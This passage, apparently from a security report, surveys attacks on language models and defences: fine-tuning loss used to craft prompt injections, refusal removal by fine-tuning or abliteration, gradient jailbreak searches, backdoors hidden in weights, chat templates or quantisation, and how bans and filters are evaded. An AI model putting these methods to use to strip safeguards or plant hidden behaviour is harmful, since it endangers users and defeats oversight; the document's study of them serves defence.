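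Their aim was prompt injection, in which an attacker plants text in a web page or email so that someone else's AI agent follows it. An attacker who wants the agent to give the reply r can search for the planted text a that minimises

−log P(r | trusted text, a)

Google's API did not return the probabilities needed for this, but the same quantity is the training loss for an example whose input is the trusted text plus the candidate text a, and whose answer is the wanted reply r. The researchers submitted their candidates as training data and chose a step size so small that the model hardly changed, so the returned loss was a noisy measurement of the original model. If one candidate gives a loss of 6 and the next a loss of 4, the wanted reply has become about seven times as likely, and the search continues from the second candidate.

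Google's service shuffled the examples before training, so the researchers also had to work out which loss belonged to which candidate. Their planted texts, nearly all shorter than 100 tokens, succeeded between 65% and 82% of the time on a standard set of injection tests, and texts made for one Gemini model often worked on others. A screen for harmful training data may not flag these examples, since the reply the attacker wants can be as harmless-looking as a wrong number.

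Labunets and colleagues reported their attack to Google in November 2024. In early April 2025, Google changed the service to rule out very small training steps and to process at least four examples at a time, so that a reported loss no longer corresponded to a single input. Both changes take some control away from honest developers, who use small steps and detailed losses to get good results. The researchers regard this conflict between usefulness and security as inherent in the feature. Their attack also shows that withholding log-probabilities in one part of an API gives limited protection when another part reports a figure calculated from them.

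### Fine-tuning services in late 2026

OpenAI is "winding down the fine-tuning API and platform", the service that most of these studies attacked, according to a customer notice quoted in the forum thread *OpenAI’s self-serve fine-tuning availability*. It stopped accepting training jobs on 7 May 2026 from organisations that had never run one, and on 2 July from those that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. The remaining customers can start new jobs until 6 January 2027. OpenAI gives no reason for the closure in its schedule, so there is no basis for calling it a response to the attacks.

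Models that customers have already trained will keep working until OpenAI retires the base model. OpenAI scheduled fine-tuned versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1-nano to shut down on 23 October 2026. As of August, the schedule listed no shutdown date for fine-tuned versions of GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 or GPT-4.1-mini. A customer who removed the refusals from one of those three could keep using the model after January, subject to whatever filters OpenAI applies to its use.

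OpenAI's decision doesn't apply to other providers. In July 2025, when Murphy and colleagues published their attack, Google was selling fine-tuning for Gemini models through Vertex AI, and Amazon was selling it for Claude 3 Haiku through Bedrock. In October 2025, Thinking Machines Lab opened Tinker, a service that trains open-weight models. Closing such a service would mainly make training less convenient, because anyone with suitable hardware can train the same models without it.

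## Direct access to the weights

Someone who downloads a model's weights can run the model on their own machine, where they control its input, how the software samples each token, and the weights themselves. They don't need a fine-tuning service or any other entry point that a provider offers.

Direct access to the weights makes every attack described so far easier. Someone with a local copy can prefill the model's reply whether or not the developer's API allows it, and can use any sampling setting. They can also compute gradients for any weight or input, and can read and overwrite the activations, the lists of numbers that a model passes from layer to layer. Only their hardware limits the number of attempts. No provider can filter the replies, keep a log or suspend an account. A developer that later finds a flaw can publish a corrected version, but it can't recall the copies people already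 have.

Owners may use direct access to the weights to get harmful help from their own copy of a model. Suppliers may use it to plant something in a model that harms the people who download it.

### Fine-tuning without a screen

Training a local copy of a model minimizes the same loss as training through a provider's service, but nobody checks the data. Murphy and colleagues had to keep harmful examples to about 2% of their dataset to get past the providers' screens, while the owner of a local copy can train entirely on harmful examples. Owners can also use LoRA, which trains only a small set of added parameters and needs much less memory than full training.

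Llama 2, which Meta released in 2023, was an early target. In tests by Qi and colleagues, a few training updates on harmful examples undid most of its refusals.

In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested whether other models hold up better by running nine attacks on 21 open models of up to eight billion parameters, five of which had extra defences. For each attack on each model, they tried 40 combinations of settings and kept the one that produced the most harmful replies while lowering the model's score on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, by no more than a tenth. They measured harm with the StrongREJECT score, which runs from 0 to 1 and reflects how specific and convincing a compliant reply is, so a score of 0.8 doesn't mean that 80% of requests succeeded.

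The condition on MMLU-Pro matters because training that makes a model compliant can also make it much less capable. Without the condition, the most harmful version of Qwen3-8B answered only 18% of MMLU-Pro questions correctly, down from 59%.

Even with the condition, at least one attack pushed every model's score above 0.74. These are the averages for the attacks that trained on harmful data.

| Attack | Average harmfulness score |
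|---|---|
| Jailbreak-tuning that sets helpfulness against caution | 0.84 |
| Harmful examples, all weights trained | 0.82 |
| Harmful examples, LoRA | 0.81 |
| Jailbreak-tuning with a trigger | 0.79 |
| Multilingual harmful examples | 0.76 |
| Jailbreak-tuning with a style instruction | 0.76 |

Jailbreak-tuning had been far more effective than plain harmful examples on OpenAI's service, but on these models it raised the score by only 0.02, probably because plain training already comes close to the maximum when all the data is harmful. Larger models were no safer. After LoRA training on harmful examples, Qwen3-32B scored 0.86 and Llama-3-70B scored 0.93, compared with 0.81 and 0.83 for the eight-billion-parameter models in the same families.

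### Removal of the refusal direction

An owner can also remove refusals without any training. At each layer, a model represents every token it reads as a vector x. Arditi and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, compared these vectors for harmful and harmless requests:

r = (average x over harmful requests) − (average x over harmless requests)

After scaling r to length 1, they removed it from the activations by projection:

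x′ = x − (r · x) r

The product r · x measures how far x extends in the direction r. If r is (0.6, 0.8) and x is (2, 1), the product is 2, and x′ is (0.8, −0.6). The new vector has no component along r, and the component at right angles to r is unchanged. Applying the same projection to the weights that produce these vectors makes the change permanent.

The researchers found such a direction in all 13 open chat models they tested, the largest of which had 72 billion parameters. Without it the models stopped refusing harmful requests, and when the researchers added it to the activations, the models refused harmless ones. The edit, often called abliteration, takes a few hundred prompts and a single GPU, according to Young (2026), in *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?*

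The edit usually does little damage to a model's other abilities. The main exception is a lower score on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues, 2025) reports that the edit lowered Gemma 2 9B's score from 61.1 to 52.8.

#### Evidence for more than one direction

Wollschläger and colleagues also used gradients to search for directions that control refusal with fewer side effects. On the same Gemma model, removing the direction they found left a TruthfulQA score of 56.7. They then looked for sets of directions b_1, …, b_N such that every combination

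r = λ_1 b_1 + … + λ_N b_N, with no λ below 0

also controls refusal. They found sets with several dimensions, so there are infinitely many usable directions. Some directions also affected refusal independently of one another, which suggests that more than one mechanism is involved.

*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 categories of refusal, including refusals of crime-related requests, of questions too vague to answer and of tasks the model can't do. In Gemma 2 9B, the directions for different categories typically had a cosine similarity of 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. Adding any of these directions had much the same effect, making the model refuse more requests of every kind. Removing the safety direction ended most safety refusals, but the model still refused roughly 30% to 50% of the requests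 that were vague or beyond its abilities.

These results weaken the claim that refusal has one direction more than they weaken the attack, because someone seeking harmful help doesn't need to remove the other kinds of refusal. The edit also may not remove the model's recognition of harm. According to *Minionese* (2026), Zhao and colleagues (2025) found that harmfulness and refusal have separate directions, and that some jailbreaks suppressed refusal while the model still represented the request as harmful. Kwon's probe gave a similar result for prefills.

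#### Newer models

Developers might have made newer models harder to edit, for instance by spreading refusal over more directions. Young tested five pairs of older and newer releases from the Qwen, Gemma, OLMo and Mistral families. He gave both models in each pair the same edits and search budget, then counted how many of 972 harmful prompts they still refused.

After edits based on refusal directions, the newer models' refusal rates ranged from 1 percentage point lower than their predecessors' to 37 points higher. Young also tried adjusting the weights, without looking for a direction, until the model processed harmful requests much as it does harmless ones. With that method, the newer models' refusal rates ranged from 26 points lower to 34 points higher. Only OLMo's increase under the direction-based edits clearly exceeded the variation between runs. Gemma's increase came from requests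 for malicious code and reversed on the public test sets.

These five pairs therefore show no general trend towards resistance. The figures also depend on a limited search, so an attacker who searched longer might remove more of the refusals.

An edited model may comply with unsafe requests without being much help, because the edit can unlock abilities the model already has but doesn't add new ones. Young cites an experiment in which removing one direction raised a model's rate of unsafe compliance from 0.10 to 0.47 but its score on a security task only from 0.46 to 0.50.

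### Gradient searches for text and vectors

The owner can leave the weights alone and use them to search for an input that gets past safety training. The best-known method for text is greedy coordinate gradient, which Zou and colleagues introduced in 2023. It looks for a string a that makes a compliant opening r likely:

minimise −log P(r | request, a)

The program uses the gradient to find token swaps that might help, tries a sample of them, keeps the best and repeats. In Qi and colleagues' tests on Llama 2, this search succeeded less often than a few training updates on harmful examples, so an owner who can retrain or edit the model has little use for it. It is more useful to someone who wants a string to try on a closed model.

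An embedding attack directly adjusts the vectors that the model receives in place of tokens, and the result need not match any entry in the vocabulary. Unlike tokens, these vectors can change smoothly, so the gradient is a much better guide for the attack. But a typical API accepts text, not vectors, so only people who run the model themselves can use this attack.

Embedding attacks aren't always the most powerful option for someone with access to the weights. In Hossain and colleagues' tests on models with seven or eight billion parameters, they increased harmfulness much less than training on harmful data did. They are still useful to evaluators because they can draw out knowledge that a model normally withholds, and do so without training it on new material.

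### Altered models in public repositories

Most people who want a model without refusals can download one that someone else has made. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) counted 3,471 models on Hugging Face whose makers had deliberately removed safety behaviour. At least 1,055 accounts published them between January 2024 and early March 2026. Hugging Face also hosted 8,164 copies of these models in compressed formats that run on ordinary computers, or about 2.4 for each original.

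The pace rose sharply after November 2025, when a free tool let people remove refusals with a single command. People published about 89 new originals a month in the 22 months before the tool appeared and about 338 a month in the four and a half months after. The tool accounted for more than half of new originals in early 2026.

An earlier count, *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025), found 11,598 uncensored models among more than 700,000 on the site. The number of new uncensored models rose from 42 to 872 between April 2023 and March 2025. The two studies' totals aren't directly comparable because they covered different periods and used different methods. 10a Labs also counted repositories rather than distinct sets of weights, and used GPT-5 to classify them, so some may be misclassified.

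Models are difficult to remove once many copies exist. Three accounts made 52% of the compressed copies, and one of them, with 936 copies, has since disappeared from Hugging Face. Even if Hugging Face acted against these uploaders, other accounts and registries might still hold the same models, and people who have already downloaded them would keep their copies.

These counts are weak evidence of harm. 10a Labs found 1,643 applications on GitHub that used or recommended uncensored models, and classified 411 of them, or 25%, as explicitly malicious. The others could be used legitimately or harmfully, and the largest category overall was general chatbots. The number of new applications began rising in mid-2025, before the surge in altered models, as such models became easier to install through Ollama. A ready-made copy that runs easily may therefore matter more to application builders than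 another altered version.

### Changes planted by a supplier

People who remove refusals from their own copy know what they have changed, but someone who downloads a copy has to trust whoever made it. Several people may have altered that copy in turn. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) found that 7% of model downloads on Hugging Face were of models that had been altered at least twice after release.

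A backdoor is a change that takes effect only under a condition the attacker has chosen. If f is the clean model and f′ the altered one, the attacker wants

f′(x) ≈ f(x) when x contains no trigger
f′(x) = the attacker's chosen behaviour when x contains the trigger

The trigger can be a word, but Li and colleagues also list long text templates, topics, a change of language and vectors that match no word. The planted behaviour can be something other than a refusal. For example, a coding assistant could write secure programs for most customers but insecure ones for a particular company.

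Ordinary testing is unlikely to uncover such a change. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10^15 sequences of three tokens, so a tester can't try them all. The attacker can also publish an adapter containing a backdoor instead of a whole model. Adapters are small files of added parameters that users combine with a model they already have, and many people share them.

Published success rates for backdoors may not carry over to current models. When Li and colleagues tested several attacks under the same conditions, methods that edit weights directly had less effect on modern open models than on earlier ones. Earlier work had found that a backdoor planted in one language worked almost perfectly in others on larger models, but in these tests, on models with one to four billion parameters, it did not transfer at all. The results cover particular methods and small models, so they don't show that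 modern models are safe from backdoors.

#### Altered chat templates

A supplier can also plant instructions without changing the weights. A downloaded model usually comes with a chat template, a short program that can contain conditions. An altered template could add a hidden instruction to every conversation, or only to those that mention a certain subject. The effect is similar to that of a poisoned system prompt, but the instruction is in a file that the application's builder may never open.

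If someone hides an instruction in a model's chat template and leaves the weights unchanged, a scan of the weights would find nothing. Tests of the model could also miss the instruction if the testers used a clean template or never mentioned the subject that triggers it. But a template is readable text, so a careful user can compare it with the original developer's version, while nobody can find a backdoor in the weights by reading billions of them.

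#### Changes that appear after compression

Quantisation compresses a model by storing each weight with fewer bits, so that the model fits on a smaller machine. A four-bit format has only 16 possible values for each weight within a group, so many different weights round to the same value. If the format rounded to whole numbers, for example, weights of 0.6 and 1.4 would both become 1.

A supplier can hide bad behaviour in a model by starting with one that misbehaves after compression, then adjusting its full-precision weights until the full-precision version behaves well. The supplier keeps each weight within the range that rounds to the same value, so compressing the model restores the bad behaviour, even though anyone who tests the published version finds nothing wrong. Egashira and colleagues demonstrated this in *Exploiting LLM Quantization* (2024), with attacks that included making the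 model write insecure code.

The person who compresses the model may not know about a planted change. 10a Labs found that the people who publish uncensored models are mostly not the people who repackage them, and a similar division of labour would let a planted change pass through an honest uploader. The supplier of the altered model has to anticipate how others will compress it, since another method may round the weights differently. The safest course for users is to test the compressed file they intend to run and not rely on results for the original.

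### Training that resists tampering

An owner can simply leave out any filter, so protection for an open model has to be in the weights and survive changes to them. TAR, short for Tampering Attack Resistance, is an attempt by Tamirisa and colleagues to train for this directly. During training it simulates attacks that fine-tune the model, then adjusts the starting weights so that the attacked version remains safe. In general form, it minimises

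average over simulated attacks of harm(attack(θ)) + λ × loss of ordinary ability(θ)

where θ stands for the weights and λ sets the balance between the two aims. The result depends on how well the simulated attacks represent real ones.

Later tests of TAR were unfavourable. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) decided against using it as a comparison in *Deep Ignorance* because it was costly and delicate to train. They cite evaluations by Qi and colleagues (2024) and Che and colleagues (2025), which found that TAR resisted fine-tuning attacks poorly and damaged the model's fluency and unrelated abilities. Hossain and colleagues found that the published TAR version of Llama-3-8B had a worst-case harmfulness score only 0.12 below that of the ordinary version. The TAR version scored about 18% on MMLU-Pro before any attack, compared with 45% for the ordinary version. Eight points of that loss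 came from answers in the wrong format, and the rest came from wrong answers.

Qi and colleagues' criticism also applies to how researchers test such defences. A defence that withstands an attack under one set of training settings may fail after a small change to them. According to a review by Casper and colleagues, which Hossain and colleagues quote, developers often report that their defences resist thousands or tens of thousands of training steps, but the best defence tested by outsiders withstood only several hundred.

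Some defences work better against a weaker attacker. Hossain and colleagues limited one attack to 64 training steps and 2% harmful data, and tuned a defence called Booster for those conditions. Booster cut the harmfulness score on Qwen3-8B from 0.56 to 0.07. Against the full attack, every version of Booster they tried left a score of at least 0.82. Booster may therefore suit a fine-tuning service, where the provider can limit the training and screen the data, but it offers little protection once anyone can train the model.

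#### Defences against direct edits

Other defences aim to stop an owner from removing a model's refusals. Dashtbani and Dmitrienko (2026), in *Addition by Subtraction*, start from the finding that a few thousand neurons are responsible for much of a model's refusal behaviour. They gradually disable those neurons while training the rest of the model to refuse, then switch them back on, so that refusal depends on more of the network.

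The table compares the paper's method with two others on Llama-3-8B. The neuron pruning attack finds and disables neurons important to refusal. Both attack columns give StrongREJECT scores, and the last column shows results on 100 harmless prompts that sound dangerous.

| Defence | Refusal direction removed | Neurons pruned | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.75 | 0.84 | 5% |
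| Circuit Breaker | 0.24 | 0.79 | 4% |
| Deep Refusal | 0.07 | 0.06 | 48% |
| Addition by Subtraction | 0.05 | 0.03 | 1% |

Addition by Subtraction matches the strongest protection in the table without making the model refuse more harmless prompts. Its 1% result makes the method look somewhat better than it is, because the researchers trained the model on other prompts from the same collection. The method was less effective on Llama-3.2-3B, where removing the refusal direction still gave a score of 0.30, down from 0.57. Dashtbani and Dmitrienko excluded fine-tuning attacks from the study, so an owner might still be able to train the refusals away.

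Conversely, defences against fine-tuning can fail against attacks that involve no fine-tuning. Young cites tests on Llama-3.1-8B in which an attacker who tried 96 edits removed refusals with 79% to 98% success against several of these defences, compared with 99% on the undefended model. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (Kuo, Smith and Yadav, 2026) found the same weakness more broadly. Well-known attacks without fine-tuning raised success rates on protected models from below 10% to between 16% and 96%. The paper proposes adding simulated direction removal to the training. Someone who has the weights can choose an attack after seeing the defence, so a useful defence has to withstand all of these methods and combinations of them.

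An alternative is to design the model so that owners who remove its refusals get useless answers. Young describes a defence that makes most answers to hazardous requests false once the refusals are gone. An attacker without expert knowledge might not notice, but the false answers could also mislead an honest researcher studying an edited model.

### Filtering of the training data

Safety training teaches a model not to share dangerous knowledge but leaves that knowledge in place. O'Brien and colleagues tried to prevent models from learning it at all. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, with and without documents related to biological threats.

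Their filter first flagged documents containing at least two terms from a list, which left more than 90% of documents unflagged. The stricter version discarded every flagged document. In another version, a classifier reviewed the flagged documents in the last stage of training and restored those that looked harmless. Filtering used less than 1% of the computing power needed for training.

The researchers measured knowledge with WMDP-Bio, which uses multiple-choice biology questions as a harmless substitute for dangerous ones. Picking the longest answer gets 46% of the original questions right, so they removed questions that models could answer from the choices alone. They also used a harder format in which the model never sees the choices together. The filtered models scored near chance in the harder format and showed no apparent loss of unrelated abilities.

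The filtered models resisted further training much better than models with earlier defences. They still had little of the targeted knowledge after 10,000 steps of training on about 300 million tokens of the kind of text that had been removed, which took 17 hours on two high-end GPUs. Circuit breaking, a form of safety training that disrupts a model's processing of harmful material, rapidly lost its effect even when the extra training used ordinary encyclopedia articles. The results differ because training can quickly uncover knowledge that a model already has, but a model has to learn missing knowledge from the new data.

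A user can also supply the missing knowledge in the prompt. The researchers wrote 1,000 questions about scientific abstracts and gave each model the relevant abstract with each question. The filtered models did well, because they could still understand a passage that contained the answer. Adding circuit breaking made them much worse at using such passages. But no combination of defences held when the attacker both fine-tuned the model and supplied the passage.

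How much this limit matters depends on where the knowledge comes from. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person without the model can also find any passage that a search tool can find. The model might still save that person time by finding and explaining material scattered across many papers. A test with a single abstract doesn't measure that benefit.

The results cover only small models, one subject and factual questions. A larger model might infer some of the missing information from other things it knows, and an attacker with more data and computing power could train for longer. Filtering also does little to prevent harms that require no specialist knowledge, such as abusive messages. Combining filtering with false training documents about biological threats did no better than filtering alone and often increased the models' scores.

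Partial data filtering may achieve little. OpenAI roughly halved the biology-related data in several of the datasets for gpt-oss, but the model did about as well on biology tests as o4-mini, which had no such reduction. *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) called data filtering promising but described safeguards for open models in general as immature.

### Worst-case tests before release

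If safeguards may not survive, a developer can ask what the model could do without them. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues at OpenAI did this for gpt-oss-120b before its release, in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025). They imagined an attacker with strong technical skills and a computing budget of millions of dollars, who could train an existing model further but not build one as good.

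Reinforcement learning that rewarded compliance with unsafe requests brought the model's refusals close to 0% without reducing its general ability. The model was then trained to be as capable as possible in biology, with a web browser and specialist data, and in cybersecurity, with a terminal and 264 hacking challenges.

The training helped considerably in biology, partly because the model had stopped refusing. The model beat OpenAI's closed model o3 by one point on a test of practical laboratory knowledge but did worse than o3 on OpenAI's other biology tests. On four further tests, run with the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, it did about as well as o3 on average and three to five points better than the open model DeepSeek R1 with browsing.

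In cybersecurity, the training raised the model's score on professional-level challenges only slightly, by less than the margin of error, and the score remained below o3's. On simulated networks, where a model has to chain many steps together, neither gpt-oss nor o3 succeeded without hints. Most failures came from general problems such as poor time management, which training in hacking didn't fix.

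OpenAI concluded in its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) that even this version did not reach "High" capability, the company's threshold for a significant increase in the risk of severe harm. The study contributed to the decision to release the weights.

This test is more informative than measuring how often the published model refuses, but it gives an estimate, not an upper limit. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their specialist datasets were small and their tools simple, and that an attacker might gain more by restoring the biology documents OpenAI had left out. They also compared their specially trained model with other open models that had received no such training. The comparison underestimates what those models could do and may exaggerate how much gpt-oss adds beyond them.

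The conclusion also applies only to gpt-oss. Open models trail the leading closed ones by less than a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2025*, so an August 2025 comparison with o3 is of little use for judging an open model released in late 2026. Wallace and colleagues warned that even small open models might eventually reach the High threshold. They also saw a risk in judging each release only against the open models already available, because a series of small increases could reach a dangerous level without any single release looking like a large step.

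## How API release and open release compare

Publishing a model's weights permanently gives outsiders every entry point at once, whereas a developer that keeps the weights can decide whether to open each one and reverse that decision later.

The table shows how available each entry point is under each kind of release in December 2026. "Open" means anyone with an ordinary account, or with a copy of the model, can use the entry point. "Limited" means it works only on some models, accounts or settings. "Closed" means an outsider can't use it. The table also covers one exit point, returned probabilities.

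| Entry or exit point | Chat application | Closed model's API | Open model hosted by a third party | Downloaded weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Limited: Claude users can save standing instructions | Open: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google | Open | Open |
| Invented earlier turns | Closed | Open: Anthropic, except for edits around reasoning blocks | Open | Open |
| Prefill | Closed | Limited: Claude Haiku 4.5 accepts it, Claude Sonnet 5.5 rejects it | Limited: each host decides | Open |
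| Sampling settings | Closed | Limited: OpenAI allows them on GPT-6 Luna with reasoning off, Anthropic's newest models reject them | Limited: each host decides | Open |
| Returned probabilities | Closed | Limited: OpenAI returns them on GPT-6 Luna with reasoning off | Limited: each host decides | Open |
| Images and audio | Open: ChatGPT | Open: OpenAI and Google, partly through separate audio models | Limited: DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on Google Cloud takes images but not audio | Open, if the model can read them |
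| Fine-tuning | Closed | Limited: Google sells it for Gemini 3.8 Flash, OpenAI is closing its service | Limited: Tinker trains some open models | Open |
| Weights and activations | Closed | Closed | Closed at the host | Open |

The chat column is based on who controls what in the garden centre's request, and the API column on the providers' documentation. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 5.5 migration guide* lists prefills and sampling settings among the inputs that now cause an error. GPT-6 Astra accepts text and images, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* marks fine-tuning as unsupported. Google deprecated sampling settings in July, and Google Cloud ignores any that a caller sends to Gemini 3.6 Flash. According to EvoLink, an API vendor, newer Gemini models also reject requests that end with the model's own turn, which would rule out prefills.

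### The argument for API release

The safety case for API release has three premises.

1. An API has fewer entry points than a downloaded model.
2. A provider can close an API's entry points after release.
3. A provider can watch how people use its API and ban those who misuse it.

If these hold, API release leaves the smaller attack surface, and mistakes in it are easier to correct.

#### The number of entry points

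The table supports the claim about numbers, since nothing in its last column is closed.

But an API also comes with tools, many of which bring in text that strangers wrote, and providers keep adding more. Since August 2026, Anthropic has released a tool for driving a web browser and a way to define new tools inside a mid-conversation system message. OpenAI lets users send GPT-6 further instructions during a task. Google is also expanding its fine-tuning service while OpenAI winds its own down. Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* record that ordinary fine-tuning became generally available for Gemini 3.8 Flash on 20 November. In September, Google Cloud added a preview of reinforcement learning for Gemini models to its console.

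In that kind of training, the customer supplies a reward function, a program or another model that scores each reply, and the training makes high-scoring replies more likely. The model writes the replies itself, so there are no example answers to screen for harmful content. OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss-120b used this method to remove the model's refusals. Google could inspect the reward function or test the finished model, but the published attacks on fine-tuning services described above didn't use this kind of training, so they don't show how well such checks work.

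Some new features come with limits. Since October, an agent that runs on Anthropic's servers can open a web address only if the address has already appeared in a user's message, a search result or a page the agent opened earlier. This makes it harder for an attacker to steal private data by planting an instruction to put the data in a web address and open it.

An API caller can therefore do less to the model than an owner can. But users of a service with many connected tools may encounter more hostile text than someone who runs a copy without tools on a laptop. An owner who connects the same tools is exposed to the same kind of text without the provider's limits.

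#### Closure after release

Anthropic's removal of prefills and sampling settings shows that a provider can close an entry point, but that doing so can cause problems for honest customers. In June 2026, a user of Antigravity, Google's coding tool, complained in the forum thread *Claude Opus 4.6 has become unusable* that more than 70% of requests to that model failed with an error about prefills. The figure is the user's own estimate, and they couldn't tell whether Anthropic or Google had changed something. In *Anyone else hit breaking changes migrating from Opus 4.6 to 4.7?*, a developer who had relied on a temperature of 0 for nearly repeatable output objected that the setting had disappeared without a notice period.

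Anthropic suggests a replacement for each legitimate use of a prefill. For example, a developer can use structured outputs, or resume an interrupted reply by quoting the end of it in a user message. These replacements take work, but with them few customers have a strong reason to need prefills.

Older models are a bigger problem for the premise, because a provider usually closes an entry point only on new models. Claude Haiku 4.5, for example, came out a year after Qi and colleagues warned about prefills, and it still accepts them. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before it retires a generally available model, unless safety or compliance requires a shorter period. It may also sell dedicated capacity to customers who want to keep a model for longer.

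Google has tried other ways to phase out old models. In September it restricted the Gemini 2.5 models to customers who had already used them, but said it would keep serving the models. J_Kvt reported in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)* that Gemini 2.5 Flash returned log-probabilities when newer Gemini models did not. Google also redirects requests for some deprecated models to their successors. It was doing this for Gemini 3.7 Flash by October, and Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes* gives 1 December as the date for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Redirection closes the old model's entry points without breaking every program that names it, but customers then get answers from a model they haven't tested.

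An old model is also usually less capable, which limits what an attacker gains from it. So closing an entry point works for models served through an API, although it can take years to take full effect, and it never takes full effect for published weights.

#### Monitoring and bans

Bans matter most against attacks that need many tries. Suppose that each try succeeds with probability p, that the provider detects each try with probability q, and that the first detection ends the account. If these events are independent, the chance of a success before the account closes is

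p / (p + q − pq)

With p at 1% and q at 5%, an attacker with one account succeeds 17% of the time. On a local copy, nobody is watching, so the same attacker can keep trying until something works. An attacker who can open 20 API accounts succeeds about 97% of the time, so the value of a ban depends on how hard an account is to replace. Anthropic's description of distillation through thousands of fake accounts suggests that a well-funded group can replace them easily.

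Resellers complicate bans further, because thousands of people may send requests through one account. In October Anthropic launched user profiles, which let a reseller identify the end customer behind each request. Google Cloud introduced a similar label in November. Both companies can now act against one person without cutting off the reseller's other customers. But the reseller assigns the labels, so a banned person who signs up again may get a new one.

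Some misuse, like the hidden code that Davies and colleagues taught GPT-4o, is visible only across many requests, so a provider has to keep records to find it. Anthropic requires 30 days of data retention for Claude Fable 5.2 unless it expressly authorises an exception. OpenAI offers zero data retention to API customers it approves, which protects confidential work but leaves less to examine afterwards.

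Filters also miss some attacks, as the ones that used ciphers and harmless training data showed. A monitor that misses many attacks is still better than no monitor, and a person with a local copy of the model doesn't have to get past one.

Together, the premises show that selling access to a given model gives outsiders less to work with than publishing it would. It doesn't follow that closed models in general are less dangerous than open ones, because the leading closed models are more capable, and a small attack surface around a very capable model may matter more than a large one around a weak model.

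### What open release gives defenders

Researchers learned much of what they know about these attacks from open models. They could not have done the work on shallow safety alignment, the refusal direction or probes for forged role markers through an API that returns only text.

*Black-Box Access Is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper et al., 2024) argues that an auditor who can only send inputs and read outputs may miss rare failures and has little way to find out what causes the failures they do find. With the weights, the auditor can use gradients to search for failures, examine the model's internal activity and fine-tune the model to bring out hidden abilities. The paper also calls for giving auditors information about the model's training and data, which the weights alone don't provide.

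Published weights also stay the same, so another group can repeat an experiment years later, when a closed model may no longer be available. Anthropic retired Claude Opus 4.1 in August 2026, for example, although researchers can apply to keep using it.

Giving auditors deep access to a model doesn't necessarily require publishing its weights. Casper and colleagues discuss ways to provide that access while protecting the weights, including restricted interfaces and secure sites. These would serve auditors chosen by a developer or regulator, but uninvited researchers couldn't check the auditors' results. Publishing the weights lets anyone examine the model, including people whose findings the developer would rather not see. It also gives attackers the same access, and they can use the refusal direction to remove the model's refusals.

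### Cases that don't fit the division

#### An open model behind a filter

Google Cloud runs DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, from a Chinese developer known for publishing its models' weights, as a managed service. A host like this can screen requests, keep logs and close accounts, just as the provider of a closed model can. But when the weights are public, a blocked user can look for another host or run an unfiltered copy.

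A filter at the host still protects the users of applications built on the service. It also makes misuse harder, though not impossible, because it stops people who lack the hardware or skill to run a large model themselves.

#### One closed model with several sellers

Developers often sell a closed model through several companies, which don't all offer the same controls. Claude Sonnet 4 is no longer available on Anthropic's API, but Google Cloud and Amazon Bedrock still sell it. With Claude Sonnet 5.5, Bedrock also accepts an older version of the computer-use tool that Anthropic's API rejects. Anthropic's check on edited histories runs on its own API but on only some cloud platforms. AWS's *GPT-6 Astra* lists a separate retirement schedule for OpenAI's model, with an end date no earlier than 8 September 2027.

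If A_1, …, A_n are the attack surfaces that n sellers offer, an attacker can choose from all of them:

A = A_1 ∪ A_2 ∪ … ∪ A_n

An entry point therefore stays open until every seller has closed it. But not every difference between sellers is a weakness. The older computer-use tool may be no easier to attack than the new one. According to OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide*, OpenRouter ignores sampling settings for that model, as it does for Opus 4.7, so the caller gains no control.

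#### Stolen weights

If someone steals a closed model's weights, the last column of the table then applies to the model. Something similar happened in 2023, when Meta offered its first LLaMA model to approved researchers and someone posted the weights online about a week later.

Theft of a closed model's weights could do more damage than a planned release of an equally capable model. A developer that plans to publish the weights can first test the worst case and remove dangerous material from the training data, while one that plans to keep them private may rely on external safeguards instead. According to OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra is the first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in the company's risk framework. Its protections include automated checks that block harmful responses, which a stolen copy would lack. The thief could also fine-tune away the model's refusals, so training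 that resists tampering would be useful for closed models too.

Running a leading model takes expensive hardware, so few people could exploit a stolen one. However, a government or a large criminal group could afford the hardware.

#### Attacks prepared on open models

An attacker can also develop an attack on an open model and then use it on a closed one. In 2023, Zou and colleagues used greedy coordinate gradient on Vicuna and related open models to find text strings that worked on many harmful requests. When they added these strings to requests for closed models, the attack succeeded on most of the test requests for GPT-3.5 but on only about 2% for Claude 2. Vicuna was trained on people's conversations with ChatGPT, which may explain the difference. Jailbreak images and instructions hidden in audio also transferred best between closely related models.

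Bans protect less when attackers can prepare on a local copy, because the provider doesn't see the failed attempts. If preparation raises the chance of success per try from 1% to 20%, the formula above gives the attacker an 83% chance of success on a single account. Open models can also help write attacks. Struppek and colleagues used a public model without refusals to produce most of their prefills.

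A developer that keeps its own weights private therefore can't avoid the effects of other developers' releases. But it can run the same searches on the same open models and train its own model against the results.

### Servers that anyone can reach

People who download a model often run it with server software such as Ollama. A wrong setting can put the server on the public internet, where strangers can use the model without an account.

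In *Mapping the Landscape of LLM Deployment in the Wild*, Hou, Han and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how common this is. They used FOFA, a search engine for internet-connected machines, to look for 15 kinds of software by features such as page titles and default ports. By 20 April 2025 they had found 320,102 public-facing services. In the samples they checked by hand, an average of 2.8% were misidentified.

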